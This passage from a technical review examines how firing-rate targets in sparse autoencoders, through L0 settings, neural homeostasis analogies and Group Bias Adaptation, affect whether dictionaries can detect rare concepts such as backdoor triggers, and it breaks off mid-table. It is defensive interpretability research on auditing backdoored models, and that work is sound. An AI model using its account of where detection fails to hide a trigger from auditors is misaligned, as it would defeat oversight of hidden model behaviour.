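A higher threshold can still be too low to exclude the faint firings. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) counts a unit as active when its activation exceeds its mean on the training data. The unit just described is inactive on nearly all of the million tokens, so its mean over all of them is about 0.00006, and every faint firing would exceed that. Its mean over only the tokens on which it fires is about 0.6, which would exclude all but the strong firings.

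Weighting firings by their strength can also fail to reveal a rare concept. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) measures a unit's purity as the share of its firings that belong to its dominant class, both with and without weighting by activation strength, but it always chooses the dominant class by counting firings. If ten of a unit's faint firings fall in one class and only one firing belongs to the rare concept, the larger class outranks the rare concept, and neither score measures how well the unit detects the rare concept.

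A threshold cannot separate the concept from surplus firings that are equally strong, and they may well be when the unit represents a broader concept or a bundle of concepts. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares units that respond mainly to one token with polysemantic units, which respond to many. The paper ranks the tokens that activate each unit most and scales the top activation to 1. The average activation for the tenth token is about 0.3 in single-token units and about 0.65 in polysemantic ones. At a threshold of half the maximum, an average polysemantic unit would still respond to all ten tokens.

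An auditor also has to choose the threshold. This is easy with labelled examples of the concept, but an unknown trigger has none. The auditor could instead look for a gap between faint and strong firings. If the concept appears once per million tokens, collecting 20 strong firings would take about 20 million tokens, and the auditor would still have to guess what those firings have in common.

Even a well-chosen threshold only improves units that exist. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes the chance that a concept is relevant when its unit fires from the chance that the SAE finds an important concept at all. To gauge the second, its author looked for 22 safety-relevant features from the dictionary with 1 million units in the one with 34 million, and counted only seven that reappeared in some related form. The count is rough, and neither dictionary had a firing-rate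 target, but it shows that high precision for known units reveals little about which concepts are missing.

### Evidence from a wrong overall L0

The main danger, then, is that a target changes a unit's direction. None of the experiments described so far tested this, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested something close to it in *Sparse but Wrong*. They trained SAEs on artificial data with known concepts and set L0 too low or too high.

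Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest example has five concepts at right angles to one another in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One concept is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the units for the other four concepts each took on a share of the correlated concept. The share was negative when the correlation was negative, and there was no mixing when there was no correlation.

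They also built a larger example with 50 concepts, whose frequencies fall from 34.5% to 5%, and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every unit was affected, especially those for common concepts. At an L0 of 18, many units were still correct, though others mixed concepts. Mixing reduced reconstruction error at an L0 of 5, where the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the correct directions.

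When only one unit may fire on each input, a unit that mixes two concepts can have a lower average error than a unit for one of them. Suppose concept A appears alone on 40% of inputs and together with concept B on another 40%, always at strength 1, and neither appears on the rest. A unit for A alone has no error on the first group but misses B entirely on the second, where its error is 1, so its average error is 0.4. Mixing A and B in the unit's direction in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4 raises the error on the first group to 0.308 but lowers it on the second to 0.077, which reduces the average to 0.154.

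Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when some inputs contain more concepts than the number of units the SAE may activate, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Their formula predicts a positive share whenever two concepts occur together and only one unit can fire. In the experiments, however, the trained SAEs did not mix uncorrelated concepts, and the shares were negative when the concepts were negatively correlated. The proof leaves out the SAE's biases, which may explain the difference.

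An L0 that is wrong early in training can also cause errors that remain after it is corrected. When L0 started at 20 and fell to the correct 11, the SAE learned the right concepts, but when it started at 2 and rose to 11, many units stayed wrong. If individual targets behave similarly, starting them too high would be safer than starting them too low.

The evidence from real language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 units on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. They measured how similar the units' directions were, since mixing the same concept into many units makes their directions more alike. They also ran over 100 tests of how well a few units can identify a labelled concept. Performance on these tests peaked at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where the directions started to become much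 more alike as L0 fell. Most of the public dictionaries they examined have an L0 below 100. The similarity measure is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding an exact optimum, because in some layers it is nearly flat over a wide range.

These experiments all vary the overall level of firing and leave each unit's rate free. In the example with 50 concepts, an L0 of 11 lets each unit fire at its own concept's frequency. A target of 22% for every unit would give the same L0 but would be wrong for nearly all of them. By the formula above, F1 could not exceed 0.37 for the rarest concept or 0.78 for the most common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train such a dictionary, so the claim that individual targets would mix concepts in the same way is an inference.

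One result on Gemma suggests that units need different rates. At an L0 of 750, some directions seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too low for some units and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each unit, also did much better at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs, which have one threshold for all units.

The artificial concepts all had frequencies of at least 5%, which is 50,000 times the frequency of a one-in-a-million concept. A target that is too high for a rare concept most resembles an L0 that is too high, which did less damage in these experiments than an L0 that was too low. If the resemblance holds, a single target for all units may harm the directions of common concepts more than those of rare ones, because it forces the units for common concepts to fire too rarely.

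## What rate homeostasis does to common and rare stimuli in the brain and in models of it

Neurons also tend towards particular firing rates. If a neuron's input becomes much weaker or stronger, the neuron gradually changes its own sensitivity until it fires about as often as before, through changes called homeostatic plasticity. It can scale all of its incoming connections (synapses) up or down together, or become easier or harder to excite, which has much the same effect as moving a firing threshold. Hengen, Lambo and colleagues (2013), in *Firing Rate Homeostasis in Visual Cortex of Freely Behaving Rodents*, found that cortical neurons returned to a set firing rate after a disturbance. These set points held across sleep and waking, though the effect differed between types of cell.

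In neuroscience, however, firing rate usually means the number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) per second, so it reflects how strongly a neuron responds as well as how often. The closest equivalent in an SAE is a unit's average activation (which the Kullback-Leibler penalty controls) rather than the share of tokens on which the unit fires. A neuron whose preferred stimulus becomes rare can therefore keep its average rate by responding more strongly to that stimulus, without responding to anything else.

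### Common orientations in visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process images, and many of its neurons respond best to edges of a particular orientation. In 2013, Benucci, Saleem and Carandini reported that when one orientation became more common than the others, average responses in the V1 of cats stayed equal across the population of neurons. Without adaptation, neurons that prefer the common orientation would have fired more on average than the rest. *Visual homeostatic processing in V1* (Nortmann, Rekauzke and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment as a rapid sequence of striped patterns, each lasting 32 milliseconds, in which one orientation appeared three to four times as often as any other. Benucci and colleagues could describe the change in responses as multiplication by factors that depended on the neuron's preferred orientation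 and on the orientation shown.

In a simplified case, eight orientations are each shown 12.5% of the time, and each neuron responds to only one of them. If one orientation rises to 30% and the other seven fall to 10% each, keeping the neurons' average responses equal requires those that prefer the common orientation to cut their response to 42% of the old level (12.5/30) and the others to raise theirs to 125%. Real neurons respond to a range of orientations, so the cats' neurons also shifted their preferences away from the common orientation. The shift was largest for neurons whose preference had been about 30 degrees from it. In these recordings, average responses were no longer equal when the common orientation made up half of the sequence.

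### When a fixed average is efficient

Efficient-coding theory, which treats the brain as trading information against the energy cost of spikes, offers a reason for keeping averages fixed. Suppose a neuron can multiply its responses by an adjustable gain $g$ but cannot change which stimuli it prefers. Let $\omega$ be its average spike count at a gain of 1, which depends on how common its preferred stimuli are, so that its actual average is $g\omega$. Raising the gain also raises the noise, but more slowly, in proportion to $g^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, the information that the neuron adds is roughly $(1-\alpha)\ln g$ plus a constant. If each spike costs $1/c$, the best gain maximises

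$$(1-\alpha)\ln g - \frac{g\omega}{c},$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$g\,\omega = (1-\alpha)\,c.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every neuron and in every environment. If a neuron's preferred stimulus becomes ten times rarer, $\omega$ falls tenfold and the best gain is ten times higher, because doubling the gain adds the same amount of information for any neuron but adds fewer spikes for one that seldom responds.

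The result holds only if groups of similar neurons produce enough spikes in the short time over which the brain reads a signal, noise doesn't grow too fast as responses get stronger, each group responds to only a small share of stimuli, and activity across the population varies in many independent ways. V1 seems to satisfy these conditions. A group of 20 similar neurons that each fire five times per second produces about ten spikes on average in a tenth of a second. The theory then predicts that the best rates differ from a fixed average by no more than about 10%. If noise is strong compared with the signal, a fixed average may be far from optimal.

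The formula puts no limit on gain, but real neurons have one. For a group that responds to 5% of stimuli, an average of ten spikes per stimulus means 200 spikes each time it responds, or ten per neuron, which is feasible. A group that responds to one stimulus in a million would need 10 million spikes each time, or 500,000 per neuron in a tenth of a second. Real neurons with such a rare preference would have to accept a much lower average or respond to other stimuli too. A two-sided target leaves an SAE unit only the second option.

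The theory can also predict responses to individual stimuli if we assume that neurons represent probabilities of what caused the image. In the simplest version, neuron $a$ responds to stimulus $s$ with strength

$$h_a(s) = \chi\,\frac{f(s \mid z_a)}{P(s)},$$

where $z_a$ is the cause that the neuron prefers, such as an edge at 40 degrees, $f(s \mid z_a)$ is the probability that this cause produces $s$, $P(s)$ is how common $s$ is, and $\chi$ is the fixed average. If $s$ becomes three times as common, every neuron's response to it falls to a third. Responses to stimuli that have become less common rise, and those to stimuli of unchanged frequency stay as they were.

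Recordings in mice show a change in the same direction, but a much smaller one. Tring, Dipoppa and Ringach (2023), in *A power law describes the magnitude of adaptation in neural populations*, measured V1 activity in five-minute blocks that had different mixes of orientations. For a stimulus with probability $p_A$ in one block and $p_B$ in another, the overall sizes of the responses, $r_A$ and $r_B$, followed

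$$\frac{r_A}{r_B} = \left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{\beta}.$$

A fixed average requires an exponent $\beta$ of −1, but the measured values were between −0.4 and −0.15. At −0.4, making a stimulus ten times as common reduces the response to 40%, so frequency times response still rises fourfold. Tring and colleagues also tried the cat experiment's design, in which one orientation was common and the rest had equal probabilities, but they still didn't find fixed averages.

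Their other main result is that the direction of the population's response, treated as a vector with one coordinate per neuron, hardly changed between blocks. The average change was about the same as that from rotating the stimulus by 1.3 degrees. Adaptation mostly changed how strongly the population responded to an orientation, while the pattern that identified the orientation stayed almost the same. If a firing-rate target also left directions unchanged, it would do little harm to an SAE.

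### Different rates for different neurons

In the theory, average firing rates are equal across groups of neurons with similar preferences, but the rates of individual neurons can differ much more. When neurons in a group are nearly interchangeable, it hardly matters how they divide the group's spikes. If their preferences differ slightly, the best division gives some neurons rates orders of magnitude higher than others and leaves a sizeable share silent. Measured rates in the cortex also span a few orders of magnitude. The brain therefore does not hold all neurons to one common rate, even where each neuron tends to return to its own rate.

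In an SAE, a group target would apply to the combined activity of all units that respond to similar tokens. Some units in the group could then fire very rarely, but the group would still have to reach the target, so this would not help with a rare concept that resembles nothing else.

Over longer periods, the number of neurons for each stimulus can change too. Horizontal and vertical edges are especially common in natural scenes, and V1 has more neurons that prefer them. A version of efficient-coding theory that adjusts neurons' preferences as well as their gains predicts this. In the best arrangement, more neurons respond to common stimuli, while each neuron's average rate stays fixed. If all neurons have the same average rate and respond equally strongly, a stimulus that is ten times as common has ten times as many neurons. A code can therefore keep rates fixed and still have few neurons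 for rare stimuli, much as ten SAE units with the same target rate might divide one common concept between them.

### Thresholds that bring model neurons to one rate

The adaptation in V1 acts on neurons that already have stimulus preferences. In models of learning, neurons develop these preferences while homeostasis is operating, which is closer to what happens when an SAE trains with a firing-rate target.

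Peter Földiák's model of 1990 is an early example. As *Representation Learning using Event-based STDP* (2017) explains, it combines three learning rules. A Hebbian rule strengthens a neuron's connections to the inputs that are active when it fires. An anti-Hebbian rule strengthens inhibition between neurons that fire together, which encourages them to represent different things. A homeostatic rule adjusts each neuron's threshold to bring its firing rate towards a target.

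SAILnet, a later model of V1, uses the same combination with spiking neurons. After each image, it changes the threshold $\theta_i$ of neuron $i$ by

$$\Delta\theta_i = \gamma\,(n_i - \rho),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of spikes the neuron fired, $\rho$ is the target number of spikes per image, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. The Hebbian rule changes the neuron's connection $w_{ik}$ to pixel $k$, whose brightness is $x_k$, by

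$$\Delta w_{ik} = \beta\, n_i\,(x_k - n_i w_{ik}),$$

with a step size $\beta$ of its own. The version in *Bio-Inspired Spiking Convolutional Neural Network using Layer-wise Sparse Coding and STDP Learning* (2016) starts every threshold at 5.

Suppose the target is 0.05 spikes per image and the step sizes are 0.1. If a neuron with a threshold of 5 fires twice on an image, its threshold rises by 0.1 × 1.95, to 5.195. A connection of strength 0.3 to a pixel of brightness 0.8 rises to 0.34. Inhibition also grows between this neuron and any other that fired on the image. If the neuron is silent on the next image, its threshold falls by 0.005 and its connections to the pixels do not change. The threshold takes 39 silent images to return to 5, so it has no net change if the neuron fires twice in every 40 images.

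Now suppose the neuron's preferred pattern occurs once in a million images. While the neuron is silent, its threshold falls by 0.005 per image, reaching zero after 1,000 images. By then the neuron has very probably started to fire on other patterns, and each time it does, the Hebbian rule moves its connections towards the image that made it fire. By the time the rare pattern appears, the neuron may prefer a different one. Unlike a lower threshold alone, this is a lasting change in what the neuron represents.

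A falling threshold can also allow a neuron to start learning. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, ran SAILnet with 250 neurons from two starting points. In one run, high thresholds and strong inhibition kept activity very low at first, and homeostasis then raised it. In the other, activity started too high and fell. The two networks ended with similar activity and similar preferences, and both matched the preferences of 250 neurons from macaque V1 about equally well. Upward pressure on rates turned nearly silent neurons into useful ones. However, the patterns they learned were edges, which are everywhere in photographs, so the experiment does not show what would happen to a rare pattern.

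### Filters learned with and without equal selection

Perrinet (2010), in *Role of homeostasis in learning sparse representations*, made the comparison needed to answer this question, although with small patches of natural images. The model learns a dictionary of 324 filters, which are image patterns that correspond to an SAE's unit directions. To encode a patch, it picks the filter that matches best, subtracts that filter's contribution and repeats this on what remains. It then updates only the filters it picked. A filter that learns something useful early is therefore picked more often and learns even more, while others learn little, as in Makhzani and Frey's experiments with a small $k$.

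Homeostasis counters this by changing how filters compete. For each filter, the model keeps track of how strong its responses usually are, and converts every new response $a$ into the share of past responses that were no stronger:

$$z_i(a) = P(a_i \le a).$$

The filter with the highest $z_i$ wins. Suppose filter A responds to a patch with strength 3, which is stronger than 60% of its past responses, and filter B responds with strength 1.9, which is stronger than 98% of its own. B wins, even though A's response is stronger. Over many patches, each filter wins equally often.

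Perrinet then trained another dictionary with this mechanism switched off and the encoding method otherwise unchanged. Both dictionaries contained edge-like filters, but the one trained without homeostasis also had broader filters and fine repeating patterns that matched textures. The dictionary trained with homeostasis had no textural filters left, because early in training the mechanism had caused them to be selected more often, and the extra updates turned them into other kinds of filter.

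Perrinet raises the possibility that the filters lost under homeostasis captured real independent features of images, but finds that the dictionary without homeostasis was slightly worse at reconstructing patches with a given number of filters. It was much worse when the reconstruction used only the order in which the filters were selected, not their exact strengths. A filter useful only for an unusual texture would barely affect these averages over 100,000 patches. The experiment also did not measure how often each texture occurred, so it shows that equal selection can change which features a dictionary contains, but not that the lost features are rare.

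The mechanism also became almost unnecessary by the end of training, because the filters' response distributions had become so similar that the model could encode patches without the correction. A dictionary trained on photographs can reach this state because edges appear in many positions and orientations with similar frequency, which provides plenty of suitable features for equally active filters. Concepts in text vary much more in frequency.

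A simpler rule adjusts gains in proportion to the logarithm of how often filters are active. Perrinet (2019), in *An Adaptive Homeostatic Algorithm for the Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, used 676 filters with 21 active on each patch, so the target rate was $p_0 = 21/676$, or 3.1%. A filter that is active on a share $p_i$ of patches has its responses multiplied by

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\ln p_i}{\ln p_0}$$

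before they compete. The multiplier is 0.66 for a filter that is active on 10% of patches and 1.33 for one that is active on 1%. At one in a million it is still only 4. Like the Kullback-Leibler penalty, this rule pushes harder as a filter becomes rarer, but the pressure grows slowly. A filter whose responses to ordinary patches are less than a quarter as strong as the winning ones could stay silent until its own pattern appears.

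As before, homeostasis changed the filters more than the accuracy of the code. Accuracy at the end of training hardly differed, but homeostasis gave the filters a more even set of orientations. Perrinet also reports a lower overall cost for the version that equalises the full distributions of responses. But that cost includes a penalty for differences between those distributions, so some of the improvement follows from how the cost is defined.

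The same experiments included a cap, which switches a filter off when its activity exceeds the target by some margin. The cap gave a slightly better result than equalising the strength of the filters' responses, but the logarithmic rule did better still. The cap leaves little room for rare features in this model, because exactly 21 filters must be active on every patch. If no filter may exceed the target by more than 5%, at least 644 of the 676 filters have to be active on some patches, and most must be close to the cap. A cap leaves room for rare features only if it is well above the average rate, as in the SAEs of Smith and colleagues.

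### Low targets and what neurons learn

A low firing-rate target might also make a neuron specialise in something rare. In *Synergies between Intrinsic and Synaptic Plasticity in Individual Model Neurons* (2004), Triesch examined a single neuron with a Hebbian rule and an output between 0 and 1. Two homeostatic rules adjusted the threshold and steepness of its response so that its outputs approached an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, in which most responses are weak and a few are strong. The strong responses dominate the Hebbian updates, which draws the neuron towards a small set of inputs.

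Triesch tested this with 10-by-10-pixel images of horizontal and vertical bars. Each of the 20 possible bars appeared in a tenth of the images. The neuron learned a single bar when its mean output was 0.05, and even when it was as low as 0.00001. Above about 0.15, it learned a mixture of two or more bars. This fits the bound from earlier sections, since a neuron that has a maximum output of 1 and responds to only one bar cannot have a mean output above 0.1.

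A target that was far too low did no damage in this test, whereas a low L0 mixed concepts together in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs. Triesch's neuron doesn't reconstruct anything, so it doesn't benefit from mixing concepts. An SAE with a target for each unit does have to reconstruct its input, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's result seems the better guide to what a low target would do there.

All the bars were equally common, but Triesch also gives a calculation that we can extend to unequal frequencies. Suppose the inputs form two clusters, each around its own typical input, and homeostasis works much faster than Hebbian learning. If the neuron responds most strongly to a cluster that makes up a share $f$ of the inputs, that cluster's share of the total pull on the neuron's weights is

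$$f\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{f}\right).$$

For two equally common clusters this is 85%, so the neuron settles close to one of them. A cluster with 10% of the inputs has 33% of the pull, which is well above its share of the inputs but still less than the other cluster's pull. The neuron will then drift towards the common cluster if the two typical inputs are equally strong and at right angles to each other. The rarer cluster needs about 19% of the inputs to break even. The mean $\mu$ cancels out of the formula, so in this idealised case the outcome depends only on the frequencies, and changing the target does not affect whether the neuron holds on to the rarer input.

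### Familiar and unfamiliar songs

Thresholds can also determine whether neurons favour common or rare inputs after learning. Blättler and Hahnloser (2011), in *An Efficient Coding Hypothesis Links Sparsity and Selectivity of Neural Responses*, trained model neurons on 46 recordings of zebra finches, 34 of one bird's song and 12 from two other birds. Each neuron received a weighted sum of the sound over the last 50 milliseconds and fired in proportion to how far this input exceeded a threshold. Training penalised input above the threshold in proportion to its size, and input below it in proportion to its square. The penalty was lowest when frequent sounds produced weak input below the threshold and rare sounds produced strong input to a few neurons.

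Blättler and Hahnloser usually trained with a threshold of zero and then varied it without changing the weights. At zero, about half the neurons were active at any time, and most responded more on average to the other birds' songs than to the familiar one. This preference persisted up to a threshold of about three standard deviations of the input. At higher thresholds, very few neurons were active, and most of them preferred the familiar song. Stronger inhibition had the same effect as a higher threshold.

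The familiar song made up most of the training data, so the neurons' preferences fitted its features best and it produced the strongest inputs. The other songs more often produced weak positive inputs. The reversal occurs because these weak inputs pass a low threshold, while only the strong inputs pass a high one.

When Blättler and Hahnloser reconstructed the sounds from the model neurons' activity, the familiar song had the smallest errors at every positive threshold they compared, even though the other songs drew stronger average responses. Above a threshold of about three, some syllables of other sounds were missing from the reconstruction because no neuron fired on them. An SAE might behave similarly on unusual text, with many units firing weakly and none matching the rare concept well. The amount of activity would then be a poor guide to whether the dictionary has learned the concept.

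The direction of the preference also depended on how varied the other songs were. When the training set contained songs from 22 other birds, the typical neuron preferred the familiar song only at very high thresholds, because more neurons had learned features that best fitted one of the other songs. The other songs made up about a quarter of the recordings in the main experiment, so they were not rare in the sense that matters for backdoors. The researchers set one threshold by hand for all neurons, so the model had no target rate for individual neurons. Changing that threshold is most like changing the overall L0 of an SAE.

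Real songbirds seem to use both settings in different parts of the brain. Neurons in field L, an early auditory area, fire often and respond to many songs. In HVC, which also helps produce song, some neurons fire rarely and respond most strongly to the bird's own song. Blättler and Hahnloser argue that the high-threshold setting suits only specialised areas because it represents unfamiliar sounds poorly.

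### What carries over to SAEs

The cortex can stabilise its average activity by changing how strongly it responds, without changing what it responds to. An SAE could similarly scale a unit's activations. Multiplying a ReLU unit's activation by a positive number never changes whether it is above zero, so a target for average activation could leave precision unchanged. Scaling therefore can't help a unit meet a target for the share of tokens on which it fires, and the unit's bias or weights have to change instead. This makes SAILnet's rule a closer comparison for bias adaptation in SAEs than the changes measured in V1.

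Giving each unit its own set point would further reduce the conflict with rare concepts. The neurons that Hengen and colleagues studied returned to a set point after a disturbance, and rates in the cortex vary widely, whereas SAILnet and Perrinet's models give every element the same rate. An SAE could imitate the cortex by first letting rates develop freely and then holding each unit near the rate it had reached. Ayonrinde's two training phases partly do this. A unit for a rare concept could then keep its low rate, but it would have to learn the concept in the first phase, because individual set points can protect such a unit from later changes but don't help it form.

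The brain also keeps adjusting throughout an animal's life. In the cat experiments, adaptation took about two seconds, or some 50 patterns, so a stimulus that was rare can soon count as common. Researchers normally freeze an SAE after training. Unlike SAILnet's neurons, a frozen SAE cannot lose a rare concept through further drift, but it also cannot form a unit for a trigger that first appears after training. Researchers can still change the threshold. As in the birdsong model, this may alter which inputs a fixed set of directions seems to favour, but it cannot add a missing direction.

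Animals have ways to treat a rare event as important. A single bout of illness can make an animal avoid a food for a long time. Chemical signals can also change how readily whole groups of neurons fire. Blättler and Hahnloser mention serotonin as one way to shift the balance between excitation and inhibition, which in their model would switch neurons between favouring familiar and unfamiliar songs. The reconstruction loss of an SAE has no comparable mechanism. It weights an error on a backdoor trigger the same as an equally large error on a comma, whatever the trigger makes the model do.

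## Group Bias Adaptation: spreading the targets over several frequency bands

Concepts in text vary greatly in frequency, so Chen and colleagues developed Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), which gives different groups of units different firing-rate targets. They prove a theorem about which concepts a unit with a given target can learn, and they test GBA on artificial data and two language models.

### How the algorithm sets firing rates

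By default, GBA has ten groups of equal size, with targets that fall from 10% of tokens to 0.01%. Each target is about 2.15 times the next (10%, 4.6%, 2.2%, 1% and so on), so every concept frequency in the range is within a factor of 1.5 of some target. Only six more groups at the same spacing would extend the range down to one token in a million.

Units compete for concepts through the reconstruction error, without anyone assigning concepts to groups. Once one unit has learned a concept, having another unit learn it too reduces the error only a little further.

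Training alternates between two kinds of update. In the gradient steps, an ordinary optimiser changes the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty, and leaves the biases alone. Meanwhile, the algorithm keeps a record for each unit of its pre-activation, which is the value $w_i\cdot x+b_i$ before any cutoff (ignoring a shared offset that centres the data). After a set number of tokens, called the buffer, it computes the unit's measured firing rate $\hat p_i$ and adjusts the bias:

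$$b_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}\max(b_i-\gamma_-\,r_i,\;-1) & \text{if } \hat p_i>p_k\\[2pt] \min(b_i+\gamma_+\,\bar r_k,\;0) & \text{if } \hat p_i<\varepsilon\\[2pt] b_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_k$ is the target for the unit's group, $r_i$ is the unit's highest pre-activation in the buffer, and $\bar r_k$ is the average of these maxima over the units in the group that fired at all. Both step sizes, $\gamma_-$ and $\gamma_+$, are normally 0.01.

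Suppose a unit in the 0.01% group has a bias of −0.2 and the buffer holds 40,000 tokens. If the unit fires 30 times and its highest pre-activation is 0.3, its rate is 0.075%, and its bias falls by 0.003. If it fires three times, its bias stays the same. If it never fires and the group's average maximum is 0.25, its bias rises by 0.0025.

Biases start at zero, where a unit with random weights fires on about half of all tokens, so every unit's firing rate starts above its target and falls toward it. If overlaps follow a bell curve and the weights stay fixed, a unit needs about 80 adjustments to reach 1% and more than 200 to reach 0.01%. The target therefore affects how often a unit fires while its direction is still forming.

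For language models, Chen and colleagues use a form of JumpReLU in which the bias decides whether a unit fires but does not reduce its output. With ReLU, a bias low enough to make a unit selective also shrinks its output, so more units have to fire to compensate. JumpReLU avoids this, but it makes surplus firings stronger. A unit with a bias of −0.2 outputs at least 0.2 whenever it fires, whereas a ReLU unit can output 0.001. An auditor can still raise the threshold, because the order of the activations is the same, but the surplus firings distort the reconstruction more than they would with ReLU.

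### A cap with a floor underneath

Nothing in the rule pushes a unit towards its target from just below. A unit in the 10% group can fire on one token in 5,000 and keep its bias almost indefinitely. The "target" is therefore mostly a cap. (On their project website, Chen and colleagues describe a symmetrical rule that raises the bias of any unit below its target, but the published algorithm does not do this.)

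The firing rates that Chen and colleagues report fit this reading. They varied the number of groups and the highest and lowest targets. Even with the lowest targets, the average target was 0.9%, so 0.9% of the dictionary would have been active on an average token if every unit had fired at its target. In the sparsest run, only about 0.2% was active. In their test on artificial data with 4,096 concepts and 16,384 units, the units matching concepts likewise fired often and the rest were largely inactive.

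In practice, the floor is one firing per 40,000 tokens, which is stricter than the stated value of ε. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues set ε to one in a million and give the buffer size for language models as 40,000 tokens. A single firing in that buffer is already a rate of 25 in a million, so only a unit that stayed silent for the whole buffer can fall below ε.

GBA therefore intervenes 250 times sooner than the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, and about 2,500 times sooner than the resampling of Bricken and colleagues. Each intervention is gentler, since it adjusts the bias slightly and leaves the weights alone, but it can be repeated many times. The main experiments train for eight passes through 100 million tokens, which allows about 20,000 adjustments.

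Suppose a unit has learned to fire only on a concept that occurs once in a million tokens. It will be silent in about 96% of buffers ($e^{-0.04}$), and its bias goes up after each silent one. This continues until the unit starts to fire on other tokens.

In the lowest group, the cap and floor are so close together that they act as a two-sided target. The cap allows four firings per buffer. If upward and downward steps are equally large and firings are independent, the two pushes balance when an empty buffer is as likely as one with five or more firings, which happens at about 2.4 firings per buffer, or one token in 17,000. The unit then fires about 60 times as often as its concept occurs, so its precision cannot exceed 1.7% unless someone raises the threshold.

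In the 10% group, the cap allows 4,000 firings per buffer, which leaves a much wider gap between the cap and the floor. This still doesn't protect the rare concept, because the unit cannot stay below the floor and nothing pushes its bias back down as it rises after every empty buffer. A real unit's firings also come in clusters, since a concept often appears several times in one document, so empty buffers are more common than the calculation assumes.

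### Which concepts a given target can reach

Chen and colleagues report that units learn a concept reliably when their firing rate is close to the concept's frequency, which they call "neuron resonance". Their theorem covers Bias Adaptation, a simplified version of the algorithm with a single group of units that all have the same target $p$.

The artificial data in the theorem contain $n$ concepts with random directions in $d$ dimensions. Each activation vector is a sum of $s$ concepts picked at random, all equally strong, so every concept has the frequency $f=s/n$. If the dictionary is wide enough, then for each concept, training brings at least one unit's direction almost exactly into line with it, provided that

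$$f \;\lesssim\; p \;\lesssim\; \min(\sqrt f,\; d f)$$

up to logarithmic factors.

The target can be higher than the concept's frequency because firings on tokens with the concept all pull the unit's weights the same way, while the surplus firings pull in many directions and largely cancel out. More dimensions leave more room for them to cancel.

Solving for $f$ gives the concepts that a given target admits:

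$$\max(p^2,\; p/d) \;\lesssim\; f \;\lesssim\; p.$$

Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. With $p=0.0001$, $p^2$ is one in 100 million and $p/d$ is about one in 23 million. A unit with this target could apparently learn concepts as rare as one in 23 million, which is 2,304 times rarer than the target. A one-in-a-billion trigger would still be too rare, since learning it would require a target of about two in a million or less.

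There are several reasons to think this range doesn't apply to real dictionaries. If it did, it would answer much of the worry about rare concepts.

The limit of $\sqrt f$ holds only when $s$ is large. With three concepts per token, the limit is closer to $f^{2/3}$, and a target of 0.0001 reaches down only to about one in a million. More concepts per token widen the range, but the proof then needs far more units, because the required number grows roughly as

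$$M \gtrsim n\left(\frac1p\right)^{s}.$$

For $p=0.0001$ and $s=3$, that is a trillion units per concept. The proof needs so many because it treats units as independent and relies on one of them starting close to each concept by chance. In practice, units interact, and Chen and colleagues recovered concepts with no more than about three units per concept. So the method works with much smaller dictionaries than the theorem requires, but without the theorem's guarantee.

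The number of units required depends heavily on a concept's strength. The exponent is one over the squared strength, which equals $s$ under the assumption that each concept has a strength of $1/\sqrt s$ in a vector of length 1. If a concept often has a strength of 0.9, the requirement falls from a trillion units per concept to about 87,000. A trigger that dominates the activation vector might therefore be much easier to learn than its frequency suggests.

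A more serious problem for rare concepts is that the theorem assumes roughly equal frequencies. Even its general version requires every concept to be as common as the most common one, up to logarithmic factors. A concept that occurs once in 23 million tokens therefore qualifies only if all the others are about that rare, and real text contains far more common ones, such as commas. The proof limits how much the part of a unit's direction that points away from the concept can grow at each step, relative to the part that points towards it. That limit depends on how much more common the most common concept is. It is only an upper bound, so a unit might still learn the rare concept. But in Triesch's calculation for a single neuron, the neuron also learned the common input, whatever the target.

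The theorem also requires any two concepts to occur almost independently, with the share of occurrences they have in common well below $1/\sqrt n$. Chen and colleagues tested this with 256 concepts, where $1/\sqrt n$ is one in 16, and recovery fell sharply as the overlap approached that level. Rare concepts often break the condition completely because they are special cases of common ones. Every marmoset is an animal, and every occurrence of the trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" is also Latin-looking text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GBA is not guaranteed to separate such hierarchies. For instance, if the data contain only the sums $a+b$ and $a-b$, two units can represent the sums perfectly without either isolating $a$.

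Finally, the theorem covers units' directions but not when they fire. At the rare end of the range, $f/p$ is 1/2,304, so even a unit with a perfect direction would have at least 2,303 false firings for each correct one at a threshold of zero.

The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so GBA can also work outside the guaranteed range, and Chen and colleagues found some combinations of target and dimension for which it did. But in their experiment with 65,536 equally common concepts, each with a frequency of 4.6 in 100,000, only targets just above that frequency worked. With 128 concepts, a much wider range of targets worked. Chen and colleagues expect real language models to resemble the experiment with 65,536 concepts.

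### Tests with known concepts

One experiment on artificial data shows directly that unsuitable targets can damage units' directions. Chen and colleagues created 128 concepts in 42 dimensions. Half of the inputs contained three concepts and half contained 20, so each concept appeared in about 9% of inputs. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 units and counted a concept as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8, or above 0.9 under a stricter test.

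| Method | Recovered at 0.8 | Recovered at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 20 active units | 100% | 98.4% |
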